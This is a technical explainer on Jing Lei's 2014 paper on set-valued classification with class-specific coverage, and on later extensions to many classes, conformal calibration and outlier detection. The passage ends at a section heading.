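# Jing Lei's "Classification with Confidence" (2014): classifiers that return more than one label when a case is ambiguous

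## What problem does the paper set out to solve?

Jing Lei's *Classification with confidence* (*Biometrika*, 2014) is about classifiers, which are rules that use the measured features of a case to decide which of several known classes it belongs to. Lei dealt with two classes, such as diseased and healthy. A standard classifier must pick one of the two for every case, but Lei's may return both when the features don't make the class clear. The user sets in advance the share of cases in each class for which the classifier may leave out the correct label, and Lei looked for the classifier that returns both labels least often within those limits.

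Statisticians call a classifier set-valued if it can return more than one label for a case. Each case still has exactly one true class, and a two-label answer means only that the features don't rule out either one. In multi-label classification, by contrast, a case can have several true labels at once, as when a patient has two diseases.

### One label for every case

An ordinary classifier takes the features of a case, x, and returns one label, y. The most anyone can learn about the label from the features is the class probability, p(y|x), which is the probability that a case with features x belongs to class y. If p(1|x) = 0.9, nine in ten cases with those features belong to class 1. The Bayes classifier picks the label with the highest class probability at every x, and no other single-label rule has a lower overall error rate. Nobody knows the true class probabilities, so practical classifiers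 are designed to approximate it.

Even the ideal rule, the Bayes classifier, is wrong nearly half the time where p(1|x) is close to one half, and the label it returns there looks the same as one it returns where p(1|x) is 0.99. Liu, Bretz and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Sets for Statistical Classification*, pointed out that this gets worse with more classes, because the chance of a mistake approaches (M − 1)/M near a point where M classes meet. Lei (2016), in the conference slides *Set-valued Classification with Confidence*, used handwritten digits to argue for returning more than one label. A standard classifier had confused some 3s with 5s and some 4s with 9s. These images are hard to label, but knowing that one of them is "3 or 5" is still useful.

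The other problem with a single label is that the overall error rate is an average of the error rates within each class, weighted by each class's share of the cases. A small class can therefore have a very high error rate without raising the total much. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016), which extended Lei's framework to many classes, gives a small example with two classes and one feature. The feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, but its mean is −1 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. Class 1 holds 95% of the cases.

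The Bayes classifier assigns label 2 only when the evidence from the feature outweighs the 19-to-1 odds in favour of class 1, which happens when x is above about 1.47. Its overall error rate is about 4%, but it misclassifies 0.7% of cases in class 1 and 68% in class 2. If class 2 is a disease, the most accurate classifier possible misses about two in three patients who have it.

One remedy is to move the boundary. In Neyman-Pearson classification, which Tong (2013) studied in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, the user caps the error rate in the class that matters more and then minimises the error rate in the other. Suppose the user will accept missing 5% of class 2. The boundary then has to move from 1.47 down to about −0.64, where the classifier mislabels 36% of class 1. A boundary at 0 gives both classes an error rate of 16%. Because the two bell curves overlap, moving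 the boundary lowers the error rate in one class only by raising it in the other, and no classifier that gives one label per case can keep both rates at or below 5%.

### Two regions that may overlap

Lei replaced the single boundary with two tolerance regions in the space of features, C₁ for class 1 and C₂ for class 2. A tolerance region is an old statistical device built to contain a stated share of a population. A case whose features lie in C₁ alone gets the label 1, and a case in C₂ alone gets the label 2. A case in both gets both labels. In the abstract, Lei describes this overlap, the ambiguous region, as where classification "needs further investigation". That might mean another test or review by a human expert.

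Plenty of pairs of regions would do as a classifier in this sense, so Lei needed a criterion for the best pair. Both Sadinle and colleagues and Wang and Qiao (2018), in *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines*, restate it as an optimisation problem:

"Classification with Confidence" seeks two regions of the feature space, C₁ and C₂, in which a classifier returns labels 1 and 2 respectively. Where the regions overlap, it returns both labels. The problem is to minimise the probability of an ambiguous result, P(X ∈ C₁ ∩ C₂), subject to P(X ∈ C₁ | Y = 1) ≥ 1 − α₁ and P(X ∈ C₂ | Y = 2) ≥ 1 − α₂. C₁ ∪ C₂ must equal the whole feature space, so that every case receives at least one label.

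X and Y stand for the features and the true class of a randomly chosen case. The goal is to make the probability of a two-label answer as small as possible, provided that C₁ contains at least a share 1 − α₁ of class 1, C₂ contains at least a share 1 − α₂ of class 2, and every possible case falls in at least one region. The user chooses the error levels α₁ and α₂. Lei called the probability of a two-label answer the ambiguity of the classifier. Wang and Qiao describe the problem as a two-sided version of Neyman-Pearson classification. The description fits because both classes now have a cap on their errors, with ambiguity as the trade-off.

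The problem needs both the coverage constraints and the minimisation of ambiguity. Any ordinary classifier has an ambiguity of zero, so minimising ambiguity would be trivial without the constraints. The constraints alone would also be trivial to satisfy, because a useless rule that returns both labels for every case always includes the correct one.

In the example with the two bell curves, the best regions are half-lines. With an error level of 5% in each class, C₁ is everything below about 0.64 and C₂ is everything above about −0.64. The 31% of cases that fall between those two values get both labels. Repeating the calculation at other error levels shows how the share of ambiguous cases changes with the error level.

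| Error level in each class | Ambiguous region | Share of cases with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.28 to 0.28 | 14% |
| 5% | −0.64 to 0.64 | 31% |
| 1% | −1.33 to 1.33 | 62% |

Returning both labels for ambiguous cases makes it possible to keep the error rate at 5% in both classes, which no single-label rule could do, but nearly a third of the cases then need a second look. At a 1% error rate, most of them do. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the second look is, and Lei leaves that judgement to the user.

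Lei's last constraint, that the regions cover the whole space, matters only when the user allows high error rates. If both error levels are 20% in the same example, the smallest half-lines that satisfy the coverage constraints end at −0.16 and 0.16. About 8% of cases would fall in the gap between them and get no label. The last constraint prevents this by requiring the regions to extend over the gap. It does not determine how to divide the gap between them, since every division gives zero ambiguity, and Sadinle and colleagues later criticised the constraint for that reason.

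In "Classification with Confidence", the user sets a tolerated error level for each class. The older approach to doubtful cases, the reject option, instead assigns a penalty to declining to answer, as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake, and minimises the expected total. Sadinle and colleagues object that such a penalty has no direct practical meaning and that practitioners may find it hard to choose. An error level is easier to interpret. A clinic may be unable to say how bad an inconclusive diagnosis is relative to a wrong one, yet have a firm view that a screening test should not miss more than one patient in twenty. Separate levels for the two classes also let the user be strict about missing the disease and more relaxed about false alarms. Choosing the levels is still a value judgement, and the user must make it before learning from the data how much ambiguity those levels entail.

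### What "confidence" means here

Wang and Qiao explain that Lei defined "confidence" as the probability that each region covers its own class (class-specific coverage), by analogy with the confidence interval in statistics. If class 2 is a disease and α₂ is 5%, then 95% of the people who have the disease will get an answer that includes it, alone or with "healthy". Lei's constraints guarantee only this kind of coverage, but readers can easily take "95% confidence" to mean something else.

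Total coverage is the probability, over all cases, that the answer includes the true label. It is a weaker guarantee than class-specific coverage. If each class has coverage of at least 95%, total coverage is also at least 95%, whatever the class proportions, but the reverse does not hold. In the example, a rule that always answers "1" has total coverage of 95% and never detects class 2. Even with total coverage of 99%, the least ambiguous rule misses about 20% of class 2, because those misses make up only 1% of all cases. Lei therefore recommended class-specific coverage for unbalanced classes.

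Liu and colleagues distinguish the two-region approach from their own, saying that it does not aim to guarantee the proportion of future cases classified correctly. The difference is slight for the ideal regions but larger for a classifier built from data. Liu and colleagues wanted the classifier a user builds to reach the promised proportion with a stated probability over the random choice of training sample. To get this guarantee, they assumed that the features in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution.

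The most harmful misreading of 95% confidence is that a particular answer has a 95% chance of being right. In the earlier example with the 5% regions, only about 40% of the cases that get the single label "2" belong to class 2. The classifier still covers 95% of each class, as it is meant to. But class 1 is nineteen times as large as class 2, and the 5% of class 1 that falls outside C₁ outnumbers the members of class 2 that get the label "2" alone. A case at x = 0.7 gets only the label "2", although its probability of belonging to class 2 is about 18%. Single answers of "1" are right more than 99% of the time, and about 93% of all single-label answers are right.

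One can directly control that last figure, the coverage among cases that receive exactly one label. According to Sadinle and colleagues, the statisticians Denis and Hebiri did so in later work on two-class problems. This figure may be more relevant to someone who acts on single answers and sends the other cases elsewhere. Lei's guarantee suits someone who is responsible for what happens to each class, such as a regulator who wants to know what share of patients a test will miss, or a lender who must not turn away too many sound applicants.

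A guarantee that the answer will be right with probability 95% for each individual case, whatever its value of x, would be better than any of these, but no useful method can give it without further assumptions. Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression* that when the features vary continuously, a method that gave this guarantee for every possible distribution from a finite sample would have to return infinitely wide predictions. Sadinle and colleagues explain that in classification, such a method would have to return every label for every case.

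That proof comes from the same line of work as *Classification with confidence*. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets*, Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2013) started with the simplest version of the problem, which has no features. The aim is to find a small region that will contain the next observation with a chosen probability. They built this region with conformal prediction, a technique whose coverage guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Lei and Wasserman added features and predicted a number. Classification was the natural next case, and Lei (2012) had already listed it as work in progress in the slides for a talk that July, *Distribution Free Prediction Sets*.

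## What is the best rule, and how well can it be learned from data?

When the true class probabilities are known, the exact solution to Lei's problem is to give each case every label whose probability is high enough, with a separate cut-off for each class. Wang and Qiao credit the proof to Lei, and Sadinle and colleagues later found a much simpler one. The derivation below uses Sadinle and colleagues' version of the main lemma.

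### Solving for one region at a time

The regions C₁ and C₂ together cover the whole feature space. Adding their probabilities therefore counts every case once and the ambiguous cases a second time, which gives

P(X ∈ C₁ ∩ C₂) = P(X ∈ C₁) + P(X ∈ C₂) − 1.

C₁ affects only the first term on the right, and the coverage constraint for class 1 involves only C₁. The same goes for C₂ and class 2. So we can solve the problem separately for each class by finding the region that contains the fewest cases overall while still containing the required share of that class.

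The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, solves problems of this kind. Suppose each point x in a region contributes a benefit f(x) and a harm g(x). Among regions with the same total benefit, the one with the least total harm consists of the points where the ratio f(x)/g(x) is highest. Any other region with that total benefit replaces some of these points with lower-ratio points, which add more harm for the same benefit.

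For C₂, the benefit is the density of the features within class 2, p(x|2), and the cost is their density among all cases, p(x). By Bayes' theorem, p(x|2)/p(x) equals p(2|x)/P(Y = 2). Since P(Y = 2) is the same at every x, ranking points by this ratio is the same as ranking them by class probability. The best regions are therefore

C₁ = {x : p(1|x) ≥ t₁} and C₂ = {x : p(2|x) ≥ t₂}.

The coverage constraints determine the thresholds. A share α₂ of class 2 must have p(2|x) below t₂, so t₂ is the α₂ quantile of p(2|x) among members of class 2.

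Lei also describes the rule in terms of hypothesis tests. For each label, the classifier tests the hypothesis that the case belongs to that class, and it returns every label whose hypothesis is not rejected. The error level of a class is the chance that its test rejects a true member. Neyman-Pearson classification sets such a level for only one class. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) developed algorithms for it in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*.

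### The price of confidence

If the classes in the earlier example with two bell curves are equally common instead, then p(2|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This rises with x, so C₂ is everything above some point. At 95% coverage the regions are still the half-lines that end at −0.645 and 0.645, because class-specific coverage depends only on how the features vary within each class. The lowest value of p(2|x) in C₂ is about 0.216, at x = −0.645, and by symmetry class 1 has the same threshold. The answer can therefore include a label whose probability is only about 22%.

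The class proportions change only the thresholds. When class 1 is nineteen times as common as class 2, the thresholds are about 0.84 for class 1 and 0.014 for class 2. The low threshold protects the rare class, since a case gets the label "2" whenever its probability of belonging to class 2 is at least about 1.4%.

With equally common classes, the thresholds and the answers change with coverage as follows.

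| Coverage of each class | Threshold for each label | Cases with both labels | Cases with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.066 | 62% | 0% |
| 95% | 0.216 | 31% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.363 | 14% | 0% |
| 84.1% | 0.500 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.579 | 0% | 7.7% |

The threshold also determines how much ambiguity grows as coverage increases. At the edge of C₂, the probability of class 2 is t₂, so extending the region to include another 1% of class 2 adds about P(Y = 2)/t₂ per cent of all cases. Just above 84.1% coverage, raising the coverage of both classes by one percentage point makes another 2% of cases ambiguous. The increase is 4.6% of cases at 95% coverage and about 15% at 99%.

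At 84.1% coverage, the two half-lines meet at zero, both thresholds are one half, and the rule is the Bayes classifier. At lower coverage, there is a gap between the half-lines where neither label reaches its threshold.

The derivation doesn't apply in that situation because it assumed that the regions cover the whole space. Sadinle and colleagues show that with two classes, a gap and an overlap can't occur together. The two class probabilities at any x add up to 1. In a gap both are below their thresholds, so t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1, while in an overlap both reach their thresholds, so t₁ + t₂ is at most 1. The ambiguity is therefore zero however a gap is divided between the regions.

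Lei assigned the whole gap to one arbitrary class, which is optimal for the problem as stated. But in the example, the gap lies around x = 0, where p(2|x) is between 0.42 and 0.58, so the hardest cases would get a single label. Sadinle and colleagues therefore looked for other remedies.

### Estimating the regions

To apply the rule to data, Lei proposed a plug-in estimator, which puts estimated probabilities into the formula for the best rule. Sadinle and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

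1. Estimate p(y|x) for each class with any standard method. Logistic regression will do, or the share of the k nearest training cases that have label y.
2. For each class, take the training cases that belong to it and compute the estimated probability of their true label.
3. Set the threshold for the class at the empirical α quantile of these values. With 200 cases and an error level of 5%, the ten lowest values may fall below the threshold, so the threshold is the eleventh lowest.
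4. Give a new case every label whose estimated probability reaches the threshold for that label.

Only the order of the estimated probabilities matters in this procedure. If a model exaggerates all its probabilities but ranks the cases correctly, the thresholds shift with them and the regions stay the same. Any score that rises with the class probability can therefore be used instead.

Using the same cases to fit the model and set the thresholds can leave the classifier's errors uncontrolled. With a single nearest neighbour, for example, every training case is its own neighbour and gets an estimated probability of 1 for its true label. Both thresholds are then 1, and the result is an ordinary single-label classifier with no control over its errors. Wang and Qiao describe a "robust implementation" suggested by Lei that avoids this by setting the thresholds on a separate tuning sample. Later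 work used the same kind of split to guarantee coverage for samples of any size.

Even with separate samples, an empirical quantile is only an estimate. If the user sets the threshold from 200 fresh cases as in step 3, the true share of missed cases exceeds 5% about 58% of the time. According to the abstract of a UC San Diego talk on Neyman-Pearson classification, people commonly cap the error rate in the sample, but the true error rate is often much larger than the cap.

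### How quickly the estimate improves

Lei derived rates of convergence for the plug-in estimator, meaning how fast the estimated regions approach the best ones as the sample grows. Sadinle and colleagues give the theorem for any number of classes and say that their proof for class-specific coverage is essentially Lei's. The theorem bounds the share of a class that the estimated region misplaces, by including cases that the best region excludes or the reverse. With high probability, this share is at most a constant times

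εₙ^γ + √(log n / n).

Here n is the sample size and εₙ is a bound on the error of the estimated class probability. The first assumption is that this bound holds at every x, except with a small probability. In the slides, Lei notes that accuracy near the threshold is enough. At 95% coverage in the example, the model needs to distinguish a probability of 0.20 from one of 0.23. An ordinary classifier needs accurate probabilities only near one half.

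The second assumption is about how many cases lie near the threshold. Among members of the class, the share whose class probability lies between t and t + s must be of order s^γ for small s, and so must the share between t − s and t. If too many cases are near the threshold, a tiny error in the estimate puts many of them on the wrong side, while with almost none there is too little data to locate the threshold accurately. In the two-normal example γ is 1, and raising t₂ by 0.01 from its value at 95% coverage would exclude about 0.3% more of class 2.

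The proof follows the two sources of error, the estimated probabilities and the estimated threshold:

- An error of at most εₙ in the probabilities can move the threshold by at most εₙ. Sampling error in the quantile comes on top. The share of cases below a given value is off by at most about √(log n / n), and by the second assumption this moves the threshold by at most a constant times that quantity to the power 1/γ.
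- A misplaced case must have a true class probability close to the true threshold. Its distance from the threshold can't be more than the error in the threshold plus another εₙ for the error in its own estimated probability.
- By the second assumption again, the share of the class within that distance is of the order of the distance to the power γ. This turns the error in the probabilities into εₙ^γ and cancels the 1/γ in the sampling error, which leaves √(log n / n).

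The theorem counts misplaced cases only among members of the class, but ambiguity depends on cases of both classes. Near the edge of C₂, a region's share of all cases is about P(Y = 2)/t₂ times its share of class 2. The misplaced share of all cases is therefore about 2.3 times the misplaced share of class 2 at 95% coverage and 7.6 times at 99%, so the amount of ambiguity is harder to get right at strict error levels.

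εₙ depends on the estimator and the number of features, d. If the class probability has smoothness β, a suitable local polynomial estimator has εₙ of order (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)). A smoothness of 1 means roughly that the class probability can't change faster than some fixed rate as x changes. Higher values mean smoother curves, for which εₙ can shrink faster as n grows. With β = 1 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, εₙ is about 0.17 for two features and 0.56 for ten. The second term of the bound is only 0.03, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities. Halving εₙ takes about 16 times as much data with two features and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

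Stronger assumptions can avoid this problem. Sadinle and colleagues cite a result for logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, where εₙ is of order (log d / n)^(1/4). With d = 1,000 features and n = 10,000 cases, that is about 0.16, slightly better than the smoothness rate for two features. The result requires the logistic model to be correct and only a few features to matter.

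### Lei's test on handwritten digits

Lei illustrated the method with a simulation and a data example, and concluded that it is easy to implement and robust. The data example used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from postal codes. According to Wang and Qiao, Lei turned these into a two-class problem by putting the digits 0, 6 and 9, which have one loop, in one class and the digit 8, which has two, in the other. Lei set both error levels to 5% and concentrated on linear methods. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman later called this conversion to two classes ad hoc.

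Wang and Qiao found that many nonlinear classifiers can meet the 5% limits on these digits without returning both labels for any image. If a linear method must return both labels for some images at that level, the ambiguity comes from the method, not the images. An ambiguous answer from an estimated rule can therefore mean either that the case is hard or that the model is poor.

### Learning the regions without estimating probabilities

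Wang and Qiao object that the plug-in approach depends heavily on how well one can estimate the class probabilities, which can be harder than classification, especially with many features. They instead adapt the support vector machine, a classifier that learns a score f(x) and uses its sign to choose the label. They replace its single boundary at f(x) = 0 with two, at −h and h, and learn the half-width h along with the score. Cases that score above h get one label, cases below −h get the other, and cases in between get both, so every case gets at least one label.

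Ideally, the method would minimise the number of training cases in the band while keeping the share of each class beyond the wrong edge within its error level. Optimising over counts is very hard, so Wang and Qiao replace them with the hinge loss, the standard penalty for support vector machines. This loss grows in proportion to how far a case lies on the wrong side, so one badly misplaced case can count as several errors and make the band too wide. To correct for this, they fit the model, reduce the weight of such cases so that each counts as roughly one error, and refit it.

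Wang and Qiao prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the score, minimising the hinge loss under the true error limits gives the same regions as Lei's best rule. This result requires both thresholds to be at most one half, which is stricter than having no gap. The equally common bell curves meet the condition at 95% coverage, but the 19-to-1 version does not, because the threshold for the large class is 0.84. Reweighting the classes can solve this problem. In their test on the digits, Wang and Qiao counted each 8 three times to offset the imbalance.

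For finite samples, a version with slightly tightened limits provably keeps both error rates within the user's levels with high probability once the sample is large enough. Its hinge loss also approaches the best achievable by scores of limited complexity at a rate of 1/√n, whatever the number of features. This rate isn't directly comparable with the much slower plug-in rate, because if no such score comes close to the best rule, more data won't close the gap. The bound also contains a factor of 1/α. With an error level of 1% and 200 cases in the smaller class, one of its terms is 28 times a constant that depends on the chosen set of scores, whereas a rule that returns both labels for everything has a loss of only 2. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for very large samples.

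The experiments are therefore the better guide to how the method performs in practice. Wang and Qiao ran three simulations with error levels of 5%, and set the thresholds for every competing method on a separate tuning sample. In the first, all the methods had to use straight boundaries although the best boundary was curved, and the new method returned both labels significantly less often than logistic regression or an ordinary support vector machine. The other two simulations had curved boundaries and two useful features among 98 or 498 useless ones. In these, the new method did at least about as well as kernel logistic regression, the best plug-in method, and better than nearest neighbours and random forests.

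For the postal digits, Lei lowered both error levels to 1%. He trained on 800 images, 200 of them 8s, and used another 800 to set the thresholds.

| Method | Missed 0s, 6s and 9s | Missed 8s | Images with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, thresholds from tuning sample | 1.02% | 1.19% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 1.00% | 1.27% | 2.7% |
| Kernel logistic regression | 0.98% | 1.25% | 3.5% |
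| Random forest | 0.95% | 1.10% | 7.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81% | 1.04% | 10.2% |
| New method, its own thresholds | 0.05% | 0.56% | 8.3% |

Thresholds set on the tuning sample achieve the target coverage only approximately, and every method that used them missed slightly more than 1% of the 8s on average. With its own thresholds, the new method stayed well within the error limits but returned both labels more than three times as often. Most of its success on the digits therefore came from setting the thresholds on separate data, as Lei advises. An ordinary support vector machine with thresholds set the same way did almost as well, and the difference between 2.5% and 2.7% is about one standard error of either figure.

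## How did the idea extend to many classes and enter conformal classification?

With three or more classes, there are several ways to measure ambiguity, so Lei's problem can be extended in more than one way. A doctor who narrows ten possible diagnoses to two has learned much more than one who narrows them to nine, although both answers contain more than one label. Sadinle and colleagues chose to minimise the average number of labels per case, and called the resulting rules LABEL, short for "least ambiguous with bounded error levels". With two classes and at least one label for every case, this average is 1 plus the probability of a two-label answer, so minimising it is the same as Lei's original problem.

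### One threshold or one for each class

LABEL has two versions. In the class-specific version, the user sets an error level for each class. The average number of labels is the sum of the probabilities of the regions C₁, C₂ and so on, so the problem again splits into one problem per class. The solution has the same form as Lei's, with one threshold for each class.

In the total-coverage version, the user sets one error level α for all cases together, and the rule has one threshold. Adding label y to the answer at x makes the answer one label longer and raises the coverage at x by p(y|x). To reach the required coverage with the fewest labels, the rule therefore adds the most probable labels first, across all cases, and stops when total coverage reaches 1 − α.

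The two versions can give nearly the same result. Sadinle and colleagues tried both on measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, to sort them into young, middle-aged and old. Requiring 90% coverage overall gave 89%, 90.7% and 92.1% in the three classes of the test sample, with 1.78 labels per animal. Requiring 90% coverage in each class separately gave 1.77 labels per animal. The classifier often could not separate neighbouring age groups, but it did not mix up young and old animals.

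Researchers in conformal prediction had reached equivalent results in a different way. A conformal predictor gives each possible label a p-value, which measures how well the case would fit with earlier cases if it had that label. It returns every label whose p-value exceeds the error level. The p-values depend on a score that the user chooses, and the score p(y|x) gives the smallest sets when the true distribution is known. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2014) proved this for class-specific coverage in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction*, as a referee pointed out to Sadinle and colleagues. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) proved it for total coverage in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*.

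The 2016 paper also shows why the choice of criterion matters once there are three classes. Lei's ambiguity also extends naturally to the share of cases that get more than one label. Suppose every case has the same class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the error level is 20%. The rule with the smallest average set always returns the two most probable labels. The rule that returns several labels least often gives all three labels to a random 60% of cases and only the top label to the rest. It has the same 20% error rate but returns 2.2 labels on average. Vovk and colleagues object that this criterion favors predictors that ignore differences among the labels other than the most probable one. With two classes, p(y|x) is the best score under both criteria.

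### Cases that get no label

Sadinle and colleagues dropped Lei's requirement that every case get a label. An empty region, where cases get no label, appears when the classes are well separated for the requested coverage, which means there was room to ask for higher coverage. Lei's method hides this by assigning arbitrary labels in that region, and with more classes, the cases labeled this way can be even more ambiguous. In one of Sadinle and colleagues' examples, with three overlapping classes and 80% coverage, the empty region includes points where all three class probabilities are close to one third.

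With two classes, filling the empty region with arbitrary labels keeps the ambiguity at zero, but with three classes, an empty region and an ambiguous region can occur together. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A case with class probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 gets two labels, while one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets none. Filling the empty region then raises coverage above the target, and a better rule might use the extra coverage to remove labels from ambiguous cases.

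If the thresholds add up to 1 or less, every case gets at least one label, so there is no empty region. A case gets no label only when each of its class probabilities is below the threshold for that class. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the thresholds would then have to add up to more than 1.

Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies for an empty region. The quick one gives each case in the region the label chosen by an ordinary single-label classifier, such as the Bayes classifier. This adds one label per case, so the average set size exceeds the smallest possible by at most the probability of the empty region. However, hard cases in the region still get only one label.

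The other remedy, accretive completion, lowers the thresholds until they add up to at most 1:

1. For each class, try lowering its threshold by a small fraction of its original value and calculate the new average number of labels.
2. Keep the reduction that adds the fewest labels, and undo the others.
3. Repeat until the thresholds add up to 1 or less.

The search only lowers thresholds, so it never reduces coverage. The final rule is also the least ambiguous one for the coverage levels it reaches. However, because the search is greedy, it may miss the best combination of thresholds.

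Sadinle and colleagues gave a small example using the iris data, which cover 50 flowers from each of three species. At 98% coverage for each species, the initial thresholds were 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660, which add up to far more than 1. Accretive completion lowered them to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Only one of the 150 flowers then received two labels, and it lies on the boundary between those two species. The same flowers were used to fit and assess the model, so the example illustrates the procedure but gives little evidence of its accuracy on new flowers.

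In the total-coverage version, lowering the single threshold to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, fills the empty region. With 100 classes, the answer would then include every label with a probability of at least 1%. Sadinle and colleagues therefore recommend the class-specific version when there are many classes and the empty region needs filling.

### Ten digits instead of two classes

Sadinle and colleagues used the same postal digits that Lei had grouped into two classes, but treated each digit as its own class. They had 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. They used two thirds of the training images to fit a classifier that estimates class probabilities from the ten nearest neighbours, and the remaining third to set the thresholds. They aimed for 95% coverage for each digit.

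The initial thresholds added up to more than 1, and some test images got no label. After accretive completion, the answers contained 1.27 labels on average and included the true digit for 98% of the test images. Coverage probably exceeded the target because completion lowered the thresholds. Ties may also have contributed, since ten neighbours can produce only eleven different probability estimates.

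The pairs of labels show which digits the classifier has trouble telling apart. It returned 3 and 5 together for 109 images, 3 and 8 for 70, and 4 and 9 for 55, but never 0 with 7 or 6 with 9. Lei's two-class version can't reveal most of these confusions. Many of the images that got several labels only after completion are also hard for people to read, which supports the objection to filling the empty region with single labels.

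### Empty answers as warnings

An empty answer, one with no labels, can also be useful because it may mean that the case resembles none of the known classes. For some of their criteria, Vovk and colleagues break ties in favour of the predictor that gives more empty answers, since they regard these as informative warnings.

Rules based on class probabilities are poorly suited to giving such warnings because the probabilities add up to 1 everywhere, even far from any training data. In the earlier example with two equally common bell curves, a case at x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the mean of class 2, but its probability of belonging to class 2 is almost 1, so it gets that label alone. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, show the same failure in a logistic regression that separated its training classes almost perfectly. It gave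 most of a distant group of test cases a high probability of belonging to one of those classes.

Density-level sets, which Lei, Robins and Wasserman had studied in their work on prediction sets, handle such cases better. A case gets label y if the density of its features within class y is high enough. At 95% coverage in the bell-curve example, the region for class 1 runs from −2.96 to 0.96 and the region for class 2 from −0.96 to 2.96, so the case at x = 10 gets no label. But about 46% of cases get both labels, compared with 31% under Lei's rule. Another 2.5% of ordinary cases get none. Density-level sets are less efficient because the region for each class depends only on that class's density, not on how it compares with the density of other classes.

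Guan and Tibshirani treat the two approaches as special cases of one problem, which is to minimise the average set size under a weighting μ(x), subject to coverage for each class. The solution gives a case label y if p(x|y)/μ(x) is high enough. Keeping μ constant produces density-level sets, and setting μ to the density of the training cases produces the class-specific LABEL rule. They instead set μ to the density of the test cases, which may include classes absent from training.

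Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, needs a batch of unlabelled test cases. It splits the training and test data in half. For each class, it trains a classifier on one half to distinguish training cases of that class from test cases, then sets the cut-off for the other half by conformal calibration. An outlier resembles the test cases but none of the training classes, so it tends to score low for every class and get an empty answer. BCOPS grew more out of density-level sets than *Classification with confidence*, which they cite among the sources for their coverage guarantee.

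### Calibrating on separate data

LABEL became a conformal method through its last step, setting the thresholds. Sadinle and colleagues fit the model on one part of the data and use the other part, the calibration cases, to set the thresholds. Lei had advised using a separate tuning sample, and this procedure, the split conformal method, adds a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. Later conformal researchers often call the resulting method LAC or THR.

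Suppose 199 calibration cases belong to a class and the error level is 5%. The user calculates the estimated probability of each case's true label and sets the threshold at the tenth smallest value. A new case from the same class loses its true label only if its value is below this threshold, meaning it is among the ten smallest of all 200 values. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new case is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks. The chance of missing its label is therefore 10 in 200, or 5%.

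This coverage guarantee holds even when the model is inaccurate, though the sets are then larger. Sadinle and colleagues also show that splitting the data preserves the plug-in estimator's convergence rates, so a good model still leads to nearly the smallest sets.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. With 199 calibration cases, the true share of missed cases averages exactly 5% across samples, but it exceeds 5% in about 46% of them. More calibration data bring the share for a particular classifier closer to 5%.

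Rare classes cause a bigger problem. With 18 calibration cases from a class, a new case from that class has a 1 in 19 chance of having the lowest value of all, which is more than the 5% error allowed. A valid rule must therefore include any class with fewer than 19 calibration cases in every answer. The formula that Sadinle and colleagues print sets the threshold at the smallest calibration value instead, which would miss one new case in six for a class with only five calibration cases.

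At an error level of 1%, each class needs at least 99 calibration cases. A problem with 1,000 classes therefore needs 99,000 labelled cases in addition to those used to train the model. If 200 of the classes fall short, every answer includes all 200 of their labels. Total coverage avoids this because it pools all the classes, but it may cover the rare ones poorly.

### Hard cases and changing data

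Lei and Wasserman's earlier result implies that the guarantee doesn't extend to each value of x. A classifier with 95% coverage in each class can therefore have much lower coverage on the blurred images of a class, offset by higher coverage on the clear ones.

It also depends on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases. If a hospital buys a new scanner and its images look different, past coverage is weak evidence of future coverage. The class-specific version still holds if only the class proportions change, because each new member of a class is still exchangeable with the calibration cases of that class. BCOPS relies on the same fact when new classes appear.

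Total coverage, by contrast, can fall when the class proportions change. In the earlier example with a rare class 2, the rule with 99% total coverage missed about a fifth of that class. If class 2 grew from 5% to half of all cases, the rule's total coverage would fall to about 90%.

No method can guarantee coverage at each x, but some aim to come close. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the best rule when the class probabilities are known, which is to add labels from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α. It cites the adaptive prediction sets of Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) as a method that aims for approximate coverage at each x. These sets use the running total of probabilities as the conformal score, so they keep the guarantee for total coverage even when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

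More even coverage generally requires more labels. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with class probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other half are hard, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A single LABEL threshold of 0.3 gives one label to each easy case and two to each hard one. This covers 83.5% of all cases with an average of 1.5 labels, but only 70% of the hard cases. Coverage of at least 83.5% at every x requires three labels for each hard case, which raises the average to 2.

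Chzhen and colleagues compared the two approaches on real images, using the running total without conformal calibration. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a standard neural network, ResNet-152. A low error limit at every x produced sets of far more than ten labels on average, while the same limit on the overall error rate produced much smaller sets. On MNIST's handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, the limit at every x gave a very low error rate with fewer than two labels on average.

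The larger sets on ImageNet still did not reach the guaranteed coverage. No one can measure the error rate at a single x from one label, so Chzhen and colleagues checked the error rate in each class, which is a weaker test. With the network's original probabilities, the error rate exceeded the limit in many classes. Rescaling the probabilities on separate data helped, but the limit held for about 90% of classes only after they also added a safety margin.

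### Limiting the size of the sets instead

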